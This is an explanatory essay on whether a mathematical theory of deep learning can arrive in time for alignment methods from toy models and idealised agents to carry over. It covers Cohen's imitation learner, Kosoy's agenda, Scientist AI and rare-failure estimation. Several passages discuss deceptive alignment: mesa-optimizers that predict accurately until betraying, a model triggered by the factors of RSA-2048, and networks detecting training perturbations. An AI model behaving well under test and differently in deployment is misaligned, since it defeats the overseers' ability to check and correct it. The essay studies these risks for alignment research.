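# Can deep learning be understood mathematically in time for alignment methods from toy settings to carry over to it?

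## The question and what "understood well enough" could mean

An alignment method is a procedure for making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some alignment methods begin as mathematics. A researcher describes an agent, specifies how it learns and chooses, and proves that it behaves well if certain assumptions hold. Other methods begin with neural networks small enough for a researcher to analyze completely. The AI systems that companies build are large neural networks, and their builders have no theory yet for determining what such a network has learned or predicting how it will act in situations unlike its training. Nobody can check whether these networks meet the assumptions in the mathematical proofs.

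Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical foundations for safe AI, describes this gap in an interview with Will Petillo. Deep learning, the set of techniques for training large neural networks, has in Kosoy's words the unfortunate feature that "we don't understand it mathematically". Her own research programme, a general theory of agents, does not focus on deep learning for that reason. She hopes that other people will eventually work out why it succeeds, and that she can then join their theory to hers. (She has other reasons too. Today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI, and she thinks the question of what "aligned" even means calls for a more general treatment.)

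Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, but Kosoy's hope has to be fulfilled before it does. If deep learning produces AGI before the theory is ready, the theory will come too late to check the systems that mattered. So the question is whether people will understand deep learning well enough, soon enough, for alignment methods to transfer, meaning that they still work in a large trained network. The answer depends a good deal on what "well enough" means.

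### What training produces

A deep learning system has four ingredients, in the description that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give. The architecture is a mathematical function built from simple steps. In a typical step, or layer, the computer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds another list, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. The entries of all those matrices and lists are the network's weights, written together as θ. Then come the data, which are examples, and the task, which is to make a number L(θ) small. This number, the loss, measures how badly the network does on the examples. Last is the learning rule. Starting from random weights, the computer repeats

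θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

many times over. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it (η is the learning rate) nudges every weight in a direction that lowers the loss.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that this average equals a measure of the distance between the model's distribution over texts and that of human writing, plus a constant that training cannot change. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to have a certain character, and to solve mathematics and coding problems. The update formula contains no term for a goal, a belief or a plan, so if a network ends up with something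 that deserves one of those names, the gradient steps produced it as a by-product.

Anyone who has the network can record every weight, gradient and activation (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). Simon and colleagues conclude that the challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the same point using image recognition. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the network's millions of weights describe it completely, but nobody could use them to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

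Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and after any small number of the rules people do know, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A network trained on the world is presumably more like Go. It has to store facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these do not follow from anything shorter. Lillicrap and Kording wrote before most of the work on looking inside language models, so their assessment of what anyone understands is dated, but their argument about compression and their basic complaint still hold. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that later work, still write that "we specify how models learn,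 but not what they learn".

A network's generalisation, meaning its behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training, shows most clearly what it has learned. Fitting the training data does not determine this behaviour. Levine reports a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, even a random one. A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit its examples perfectly but give very different outputs on other inputs. In practice, training usually finds a setting that does well on fresh data from the same source. Nobody can yet derive this from the four ingredients, and it gives little assurance about data from a different source. Kosoy worries about that second case. She argues that an AI capable enough to defend people against dangerous AI would have to act far outside its human-written training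 data, and it is unclear whether it would stay aligned there.

### Toy models and idealised agents

Researchers who cannot analyse the real thing simplify it, and there are two quite different ways of doing so.

A toy model is a system small or simple enough to solve or inspect completely. One of Levine's examples is a network from Elhage and colleagues that must represent many features (properties of the input) in a space with fewer dimensions. When the features are rarely active, their directions in that space form regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five features in a plane. In another example, researchers trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo a prime, and found an algorithm based on Fourier analysis in its weights. Both are real trained networks, but they are tiny and use artificial data.

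An idealised agent is a mathematical object with abilities that no machine has. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of the perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the actions that maximise its expected reward. No algorithm can implement it, because some of those programs run forever and no general procedure can identify which. Levine notes that the utility maximiser of economics, a less extreme idealisation, would still need unbounded computing power, because it updates its beliefs exactly and optimises over an exponentially large space of futures.

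Results about toy models and results about idealised agents can fail to transfer for different reasons. A larger network trained on richer data may behave differently from the toy model, but researchers can at least train one and check. With an idealised agent, it may be unclear what to check. The proof refers to a prior (the agent's beliefs before it sees any data) and a utility function, but a trained network is a list of weights in which neither is labelled.

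Kosoy mentions reasoning by analogy as a fallback if no theory of deep learning arrives. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation, has a solid mathematical theory. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and lacks such a theory, but its designers modelled it on Q-learning. Perhaps someone could build an aligned system in the same way, as a heuristic copy of an algorithm with a proof. But the designers of deep Q-learning could test their copy and fix it when it failed, and Kosoy says that trial and error is no longer acceptable once a failure would be a global catastrophe.

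### Three standards of understanding

People who say that a theory of deep learning is, or isn't, on its way can have very different things in mind. At least three are worth separating:

1. **Predicting aggregates.** The theory predicts quantities averaged over many inputs or many weights, above all the loss that a network of a given size will reach on given data.
2. **Predicting selection.** Many weight settings fit the data equally well. The theory predicts which of them training will arrive at, and so how the network will generalise.
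3. **Bounding rare behaviour.** Someone can explain one particular finished network well enough to put a ceiling on the probability of dangerous behaviour that no test has turned up.

Simon and colleagues mostly want to predict aggregates. They propose a physics-like theory, "learning mechanics", and say that the research behind it favours accurate average-case predictions (about typical behaviour) over worst-case bounds (which would hold for every input or every network). This would be enough for alignment claims about averages. Suppose a developer claims that a model's average score on some measure of helpfulness will hold up when the next version is ten times larger. Today the support for such a claim is a trend line, and Kosoy objects that behaviour can change abruptly at a point beyond the last measurement. She compares the situation with climate science. Physics explains why carbon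 dioxide warms the planet, whereas AI researchers are like people who have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature and can argue about it forever. A theory of aggregates would supply part of the explanation they lack.

It would leave open what a network with a given loss does. Two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as Levine points out, depending on which algorithm training found. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 pretraining runs with different random seeds, each followed by fine-tuning, a further round of training. Lower final pretraining loss went with better generalisation after fine-tuning, but the correlation was −0.41, so loss accounted for only about 17% of the variance. Among the tenth of runs with the lowest loss, 2 of 27 were high performers, which is statistically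 indistinguishable from the overall rate of 5.4%. Yet pretraining did much to determine how these networks would generalise. In a group of seven seeds, the pretraining seed explained about 90% of the variation in generalisation. That figure is surely inflated, since those seven were chosen to span the whole range, but in 43 randomly sampled seeds the differences between pretraining runs still outweighed those between fine-tuning runs.

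Any claim of the form "a system trained this way will pursue the intended goal in new situations" is a claim about selection. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes this unusually explicit. It considers an AI that only makes predictions and argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Two of the argument's three components concern selection: dangerous predictors are rare among all the predictors with any given loss, and training does not concentrate probability on the dangerous ones. A theorem turns the argument into a bound on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor. The bound is reassuring only if the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share is small. The paper gives reasons to expect a small factor, but calculating it for a real training run would require the missing theory of selection.

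Other claims are about a single deployed system, for example that it will never help a stranger build a weapon. Averages can mislead badly here, because a system can perform excellently on average and still have rare, severe failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream evaluation, which reports average performance, with alignment, which has to bound the worst outcomes.

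Random testing cannot measure very small failure probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that a model's output has some bad property when its input comes from a given distribution. With n random tests, we will almost always miss a behaviour much rarer than one in n, so we cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. If a million tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million. At a billion queries a day, a realistic load for a popular model, that still allows up to about three thousand failures daily.

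Better sampling helps up to a point. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's activations so that harmful outputs become common, samples from the altered model, and corrects for the alteration. It can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But each probability is for a given query, which somebody still has to think of. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities over inputs, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, but so far only in transformers of one to four layers, where the bad behaviour is outputting one particular token.

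All of this also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Users who attack the model break that assumption, and the model itself might too. Barez and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has different aims. For such a model, a clean test record could be a bad sign. Formal verification would give a worst-case guarantee, covering inputs that no tester thought of. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

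Meeting one of the three standards doesn't always require meeting the others, so they don't quite form a ranking with aggregates at the bottom. Someone who could bound the behaviour of a finished network would not need to know why training had produced it. Conversely, a proof that some training procedure almost never yields a dangerous network would make it less urgent to look inside any particular one. A bound also doesn't require human understanding. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because they are meant for an algorithm that uses them to estimate how the network behaves. If that can work, Lillicrap and Kording's compression argument is much weaker, since the short version is mainly for people.

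Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into three levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the parts and algorithms inside a trained network that produce its behaviour, is the biology. The highest level is a psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect that study at all three levels will be necessary, and they compare the levels roughly to the three that David Marr distinguished in any computing system: the physical implementation, the algorithm, and what the system computes.

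The comparison is useful mainly for showing how far alignment claims are from the existing mathematics. The claims are nearly always psychological ("the model will not deceive its users"), while the mathematics is most advanced at the level of physics. Selection doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels, since it is a question about training dynamics whose answer is an algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that physics was the right model. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each cell in a brain may be unique and still affected by events as far back as birth, and the weights of a trained network are arguably more like the cells than like the atoms. If so, theorists could become very good at predicting averages without getting much closer to the claims that alignment depends on.

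## Alignment methods designed for idealised agents, and where their guarantees stop

Some alignment methods come with a proof. We can see what happens to such a proof when the system is a large neural network by working through one example, an algorithm for imitating a human.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so mistakes in one run don't carry over to the next. This agent gets only one run, in which a single mistake can change everything that follows. Its training therefore never ends, and at any step it can hand the decision back to the demonstrator. The aim is for it to do this less and less often, while disasters that were very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely.

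### How the algorithm works

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis, or demonstrator model, gives a probability for every action after every possible history. The list can be enormous. It could contain every computer program that runs in linear time, for instance, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step the agent does four things:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the steps at which the demonstrator acted. A model that gave a high probability to what the demonstrator did gains weight.
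2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The programmers choose α, a small number, in advance.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

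Suppose the agent has kept two models and there are two possible actions, A and B. One model assigns them probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and the other assigns (0.5, 0.5). The agent takes A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. An agent that averaged the two models with equal weights would take A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and would never ask.

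If the true model is among those kept, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The action's total probability can be slightly higher, because the demonstrator may also choose it when the agent asks. If the (0.7, 0.3) model is true, for example, B happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. In general, when the agent asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone, and an action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero. These factors multiply over many steps, so a useful guarantee also requires the agent to ask less and less often.

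This caution is aimed at a particular kind of bad hypothesis. Some programs that predict a person well may do so by simulating an intelligent agent with its own aims, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve those aims. Researchers call such an agent a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a mesa-optimizer whose aims differ from those it was selected for. Suppose a mesa-optimizer gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.99 and the true model gives it one in a million. Then the agent being trained takes the action with a probability of at most one in a million and asks the demonstrator at least 99% of the time. The demonstrator's answer will count heavily against the bad model.

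### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns any event over a fixed number of steps. If the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting has an upper bound, and this bound goes to zero as the original probability does. Another theorem limits the questions. Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over all time. The expected total is at most

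|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the weight that the true model had at the start. The agent may never stop asking altogether, but it asks more and more rarely.

Both results require realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is on the list and w is therefore greater than zero. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many contexts, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Both results also need α to be far below w, because the probability that the true model ever drops out of the kept set can be as high as α/w. Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on estimating w. The theorem about bad events also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is dangerous, the imitator will be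 too.

In a toy example with 531,441 demonstrator models, the imitator helps a travel agent choose restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps it queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theorems guarantee far less. If all the models start with equal weight, then with the α used here (10⁻¹⁴) the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for a total that can't have been much above 487. With the same numbers, the bound on the probability of a bad event over all 32,768 steps falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The result therefore shows that safe imitation of this kind is possible in principle, but its bounds are too loose to be of practical use yet.

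Michael Cohen announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). He wrote that the bounds could probably be much tighter, and that removing mesa-optimizers in practice might still be hard. In a comment, Koen Holtman showed how much the protection depends on α. If there are ten billion equally weighted models and α is 10⁻⁴, the agent keeps only ten thousand of them, almost certainly without the true one, and nothing prevents a disaster if those ten thousand all turn against the demonstrator at once. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the agent keeps all the models, and the true one can block the disaster.

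A small α also makes the agent ask more questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a hard case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions, and at each decision at least one bad hypothesis disagrees with the correct one. The agent has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows like one over the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought that this probability might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen conceded the point but found the case preposterous as a picture of the real world, because most wrong models would fail at once and each early observation would eliminate a large share of them. Cohen said that what matters later is how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the correct one.

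Kosoy then sketched an algorithm, for a simplified setting, whose number of questions depends mainly on that ratio. Christiano accepted her analysis but still worried that the ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to specify, it would not be surprising for a treacherous model to be 100 bits shorter. Cohen guessed that the honest model should be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole. Neither had a way to settle the disagreement, and depending on who is right, the method could need very few questions or an astronomical number.

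### When training returns one network

All of this assumes real Bayesian inference over a list of models, but gradient descent returns one network. If we run the algorithm with that network as the only model, the lowest probability for each action is the network's own. These probabilities add up to 1, so no probability is left over for asking for help, and the agent never does.

In the earlier example, training might return a single network that outputs (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5), or something in between. In every case, the disagreement that made the agent cautious is lost. An output of (0.5, 0.5) could mean either that the person chooses at random or that the network cannot predict what the person would do. And if the network is a mesa-optimizer, there is no honest model to limit its probabilities.

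Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", made this objection under michaelcohen's post, though not at the first attempt. He began by saying that Cohen had assumed the whole problem away, by supposing that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating stands for the training process. This process selects among models, some of which may be mesa-optimizers, and the algorithm does limit the harm from selecting a bad one. Hubinger withdrew his comment. (Shah agreed with him, however, that the paper mostly doesn't address what makes inner alignment hard in practice.)

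Hubinger kept one objection, which concerns gradient descent. In his view, most of the danger comes from the ways it differs from Bayesian updating, and developers will keep using it however much computing power they have, because local search requires so much less computation. He compared gradient descent to picking the single most probable hypothesis, and saw no easy way to extend it to find a set of top hypotheses. Christiano made the same comparison, and added that running many hypotheses instead of one would multiply the computation needed to use the system.

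Kosoy thought Hubinger's first comment "completely unfair". She argued that inner alignment is a problem even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is progress. She added that the lack of a mathematical account of deep learning is a separate and broader problem. She also proposed stand-ins for the weighted list, such as training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and probably more so as they get larger. When Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry about correlated errors, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

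The 278 pretraining runs described in the previous section give Kosoy some support, since different random seeds led to quite different generalisation. But the theorem also requires some member of the set to be right about the demonstrator at every step, and nobody can show this for a collection of ten networks, or even a thousand.

### Training on artificial worlds

Kosoy had another suggestion, which needs only one network. Developers would first train it on a huge number of artificial worlds, sampled from a simplicity prior (a distribution in which shorter programs are more likely, here with a limit on how much computation they use). She called this meta-learning, since the network would be learning how to be a careful predictor, and would learn nothing yet about our world. In an artificial world the developers know the true probability qᵢ of each outcome, so they can reward caution directly.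 If the network asks for help, it gets a reward of 0. If it predicts probabilities pᵢ, it gets

1 − (1 − δ) · maxᵢ (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

where δ and ε are constants between 0 and 1. A perfect prediction earns δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is tiny, the reward turns negative as soon as the network overestimates any outcome's probability by more than about 11%, and it would have done better to ask. Kosoy said that the formula was probably not quite right and offered it as a direction.

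Hubinger answered that nobody could be sure the network would pursue this reward, which is the inner alignment problem again. The proposal lacks the check in Cohen's algorithm, which always requires agreement from the true model. Kosoy replied that developers could measure how close the network comes to the best possible score. If it makes almost no bad predictions in n artificial worlds, and reality is like one more draw from the same prior, the chance of failure in reality is about 1/n.

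This calculation fails if the network can distinguish training from deployment. Hubinger's example was a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers can't produce the factors, so they can't test how the model would respond to them. Kosoy replied that in her scheme training and deployment are draws from the same distribution, so the network has no basis for distinguishing them. Hubinger thought any competitive system would have to learn from real data, which would give it plenty of clues about whether training was over.

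By this stage Hubinger and Kosoy were using "realizability" in two senses. Hubinger meant that the correct model has some non-zero prior probability, which he found "cold comfort" if the search reaches a deceptive model first. Kosoy meant that the guarantees scale with the truth's prior probability, so one can treat the real world as a sample from the prior. Hubinger agreed that, under her definition, the difficulty lies in the assumption, and he seriously doubted that it would hold in practice.

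His doubt seems justified. In the weak sense, realizability doesn't help with a single network, because which network the developers get depends on the search. In the strong sense it does help, but the developers must then be able to sample artificial worlds that stand in for ours, including its internet and its AI laboratories. Newer evidence also suggests that a network might be able to recognise training whatever the data look like. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, report on its *Research* page that open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect which sentence's activations have been disturbed. Given examples, the models can also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers use in training. No one has yet shown a model using this ability to recognise training unprompted.

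Cohen himself doubts that imitation needs so much protection. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one from Hubinger and colleagues and one from Christiano, and conclude that all six are flawed. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion covers only imitation, and today's developers also train their models by rewarding them for solving problems.

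### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's own, much broader programme seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular design is aligned. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, which gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. Much of the agenda consists of fixing AIXI's flaws.

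Since no computer can run AIXI, the first task is to find simpler agents that a computer can run. We know of some, such as agents that assume a world with a modest number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. But these worlds are far too simple to model ours, and they contain no irreversible actions, which Kosoy calls traps. If we allow traps, even approximating the best policy becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time in the worst case.

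Traps also undermine the usual guarantee that a learner will eventually do almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Suppose in one possible world action A leads to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one, and in another it's the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking a permanent mistake.

Realizability is another problem, and it is harder here than it was for imitation. An imitator can be bigger than the person it models, but an agent that models the whole world is part of that world and can't contain a complete simulation of it. Other agents make this worse. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy's main response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open.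 She has used it to build a hypothetical alignment protocol, "Physicalist Superimitation", intended to learn a user's values reliably and act on them.

Kosoy's theory could begin to apply to neural networks if someone proved that gradient descent on large networks approximates Bayesianism, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data whenever the truth belongs to some rich class of hypotheses. In the debate under michaelcohen's post, she said that she expects this of any effective learning algorithm. She acknowledged that the proof would be non-trivial, and that a safety guarantee would also require modifying the algorithm so that it holds back when its confidence is low. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, with most of the work still to come.

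### QACI

Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") is an attempt to write down a safe goal entirely in mathematics. A person receives a file containing a question, works for a fixed interval, and saves an answer. The goal is defined by what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else. Leake chains many of these counterfactual answers together to get the equivalent of a very long period of human reflection, whose final output is the utility function the AI should maximise.

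The definition picks out the two files by referring to all computable models of the universe, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody could evaluate such an expression. An ideal agent could still act on its best guess about the value, but gradient descent needs a loss that a computer can calculate at every step. Even if someone found a computable substitute, a low loss would show that the network's outputs scored well on the training data but wouldn't prove that the network had adopted the goal.

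### From a Bayesian oracle to Scientist AI

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and Cohen (2024) try to bring the Bayesian approach closer to something people can train. They start with a set of theories, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. If the true theory is in the set, the highest of these probabilities is an upper bound on the real one, and a safeguard can block any action for which the bound is too high. The reasoning is the same as in the imitation algorithm, except that it uses the maximum over predictions of harm instead of the minimum over permissions. Calculating the bounds takes enough computing power to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the updated weights on all the theories.

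*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would supply such predictions without having goals of its own. The fullest account so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the argument about rare dangerous predictors from the previous section. Its design has three main parts:

- **Contextualisation.** Before training, software rewrites ordinary text as a record of who said what. "X" becomes "this author wrote X", which is true whether or not X is. The truth of X becomes something for the network to estimate, so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them.
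- **Consequence invariance.** Nothing in training rewards a network for what happens in the world after someone uses its predictions.
- **A guardrail.** Separate code withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of harm by too much.

One network is trained to give the answers that the full Bayesian posterior would give. This faces the one-network problem directly, since any weighing of hypotheses now has to happen inside the network, and it may do so badly. The safety theorem therefore allows for imperfect networks:

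P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

Untrained networks with random weights are first grouped by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines because a separate requirement states that a finite C exists. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that no one has formally established a small R for any specific scenario.

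The paper gives the example of a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of networks made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure means very little without it, because a single mechanism inside the network, such as a mesa-optimizer, could cause all 10,000 errors.

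The paper replies that networks with this kind of mechanism are still rare among those with the same loss, and that nothing in training directly favours them. That may be true, but networks with random weights practically never have a low loss, so we can't sample the low-loss ones and count how many are dangerous. Intuitions about typical random networks may also not apply to low-loss ones. The paper suggests searching for dangerous networks at a given loss, and notes that this could refute the claim that R is small but could not, on its own, certify it.

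The paper also gives requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm. Its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the training data don't reveal. LawZero's July 2026 announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, fairly describes it as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and mentions experiments that would test the assumptions. Of the methods in this section, Scientist AI comes closest to a plan for training an actual network.

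### Idealised theory or a science of deep learning

Researchers disagree about what follows from gaps like these. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defends idealised work on the grounds that a proof reduces the problem to checking its assumptions. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol won't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. People still have to verify that the assumptions hold, but they know what to verify, whereas a mistake could be anywhere in a chain of heuristic steps. She adds that data without a theory are a poor guide to new domains, larger scales or different architectures.

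The debate about the imitation algorithm supports her view to some extent. Hubinger and Kosoy disagreed about almost everything, but they identified the assumption that their disagreement depended on. Abram Demski complains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post from the same year, that most work on inner alignment had been informal and had led to misconceptions. Even Hubinger, who named the problem, at first misread which part of the set-up was Bayesian, in a comment he later withdrew.

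Christiano had made the case for the other side in 2016, under the name "prosaic" alignment. AGI might come from scaled-up versions of existing techniques, he argued, without any deep new insight into intelligence. If so, it could arrive fairly soon, and researchers should look for alignment methods that work with those techniques. They could also start experimenting at once, because the techniques already existed. Ten years later the strongest AI systems are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the bet looks good so far. (Christiano has since turned to mathematical explanations of trained networks, the subject of a later section.)

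*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* takes a position between the two. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a point at which an AI's capabilities jump ahead and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. The essay accepts that this might happen, and that methods found by trial and error might then fail. It argues that the more researchers assume about future AI, the more they can prove or test, but the likelier it is that one of their assumptions is false. It considers it too strong an assumption that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023. It also argues that agent foundations, the field that includes work like Kosoy's, has made little progress because it assumes only that future systems will be agents of some kind. The essay finds it reasonable to assume that they will be neural networks, because general principles about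 how networks learn could survive a jump in capability even if particular alignment methods do not.

Cohen's imitator contains no neural network, yet it still needs protection from mesa-optimizers. The essay therefore goes too far in treating inner alignment as a problem that arises only when people build AI in a particular way, and so as one that agent foundations can't do much about. But how often gradient descent selects a mesa-optimizer depends on what gradient descent favours, which we can't learn from theorems about ideal agents.

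A commenter on the essay guessed that its opponents would say human values have to survive both the arrival of very capable neural networks and whatever those networks build next, which might not be a neural network. A theory of agents might help with the second transition, but a theory of deep learning would not. This advantage is real but matters only if people get through the first transition. For that, the idealised methods need facts about networks that their mathematics doesn't supply: whether honest models are simpler than treacherous ones, whether separately trained networks disagree when they should, and how far training can multiply a small share of dangerous ones.

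## What mathematics can predict about training

Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on training examples carries over to new ones, used to be the obvious place to look for facts about what trained networks do. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with someone who wants to pick good mangoes at a market by colour and softness. Any rule for telling good mangoes from bad is a hypothesis, with an error rate on the mangoes already tried and a true error rate on all the mangoes the market might sell. For a rule fixed in advance, a large sample makes the two rates close. But the person picks a rule after trying the mangoes, and with enough rules to choose from, some bad rule will fit the sample by luck.

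The theory therefore bounds the gap between the two error rates for all the rules at once, and more rules make the bound looser. In the simplest case, with H hypotheses and m independent examples, the gap is at most

√[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

for every hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand rules and a thousand mangoes, that is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Infinite sets of rules need a subtler measure of size, called capacity, but the principle is the same.

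### The random-label experiment

The formula is useless for neural networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap comes to about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. The actual gap was between 11 and 14 points.

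A better measure of capacity might tighten a loose bound, but Zhang and colleagues ruled out a large family of such measures with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training photo a random label. The network still learned every label, with the same settings and only somewhat longer training. It scored 9.78% on new photos, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy with a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

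The architecture, images and training algorithm were the same with real and random labels, so a bound calculated from these alone must be the same in both cases. With random labels, the true gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 points, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the real labels too. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the result either, since switching off two of them lowered accuracy on new photos only from 89% to 86%. Any explanation of generalisation therefore has to involve the labels, and so the structure of the data.

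*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to bounds that this argument does not apply to. Before training, we give each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h), and ln H in the formula becomes ln 1/P(h). The bound then depends on the prior probability of the chosen hypothesis, not on the number of hypotheses. If the prior favours networks with short descriptions, a network that has learned real labels may compress well enough to get a useful bound. But a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe, which puts the bound above 100%.

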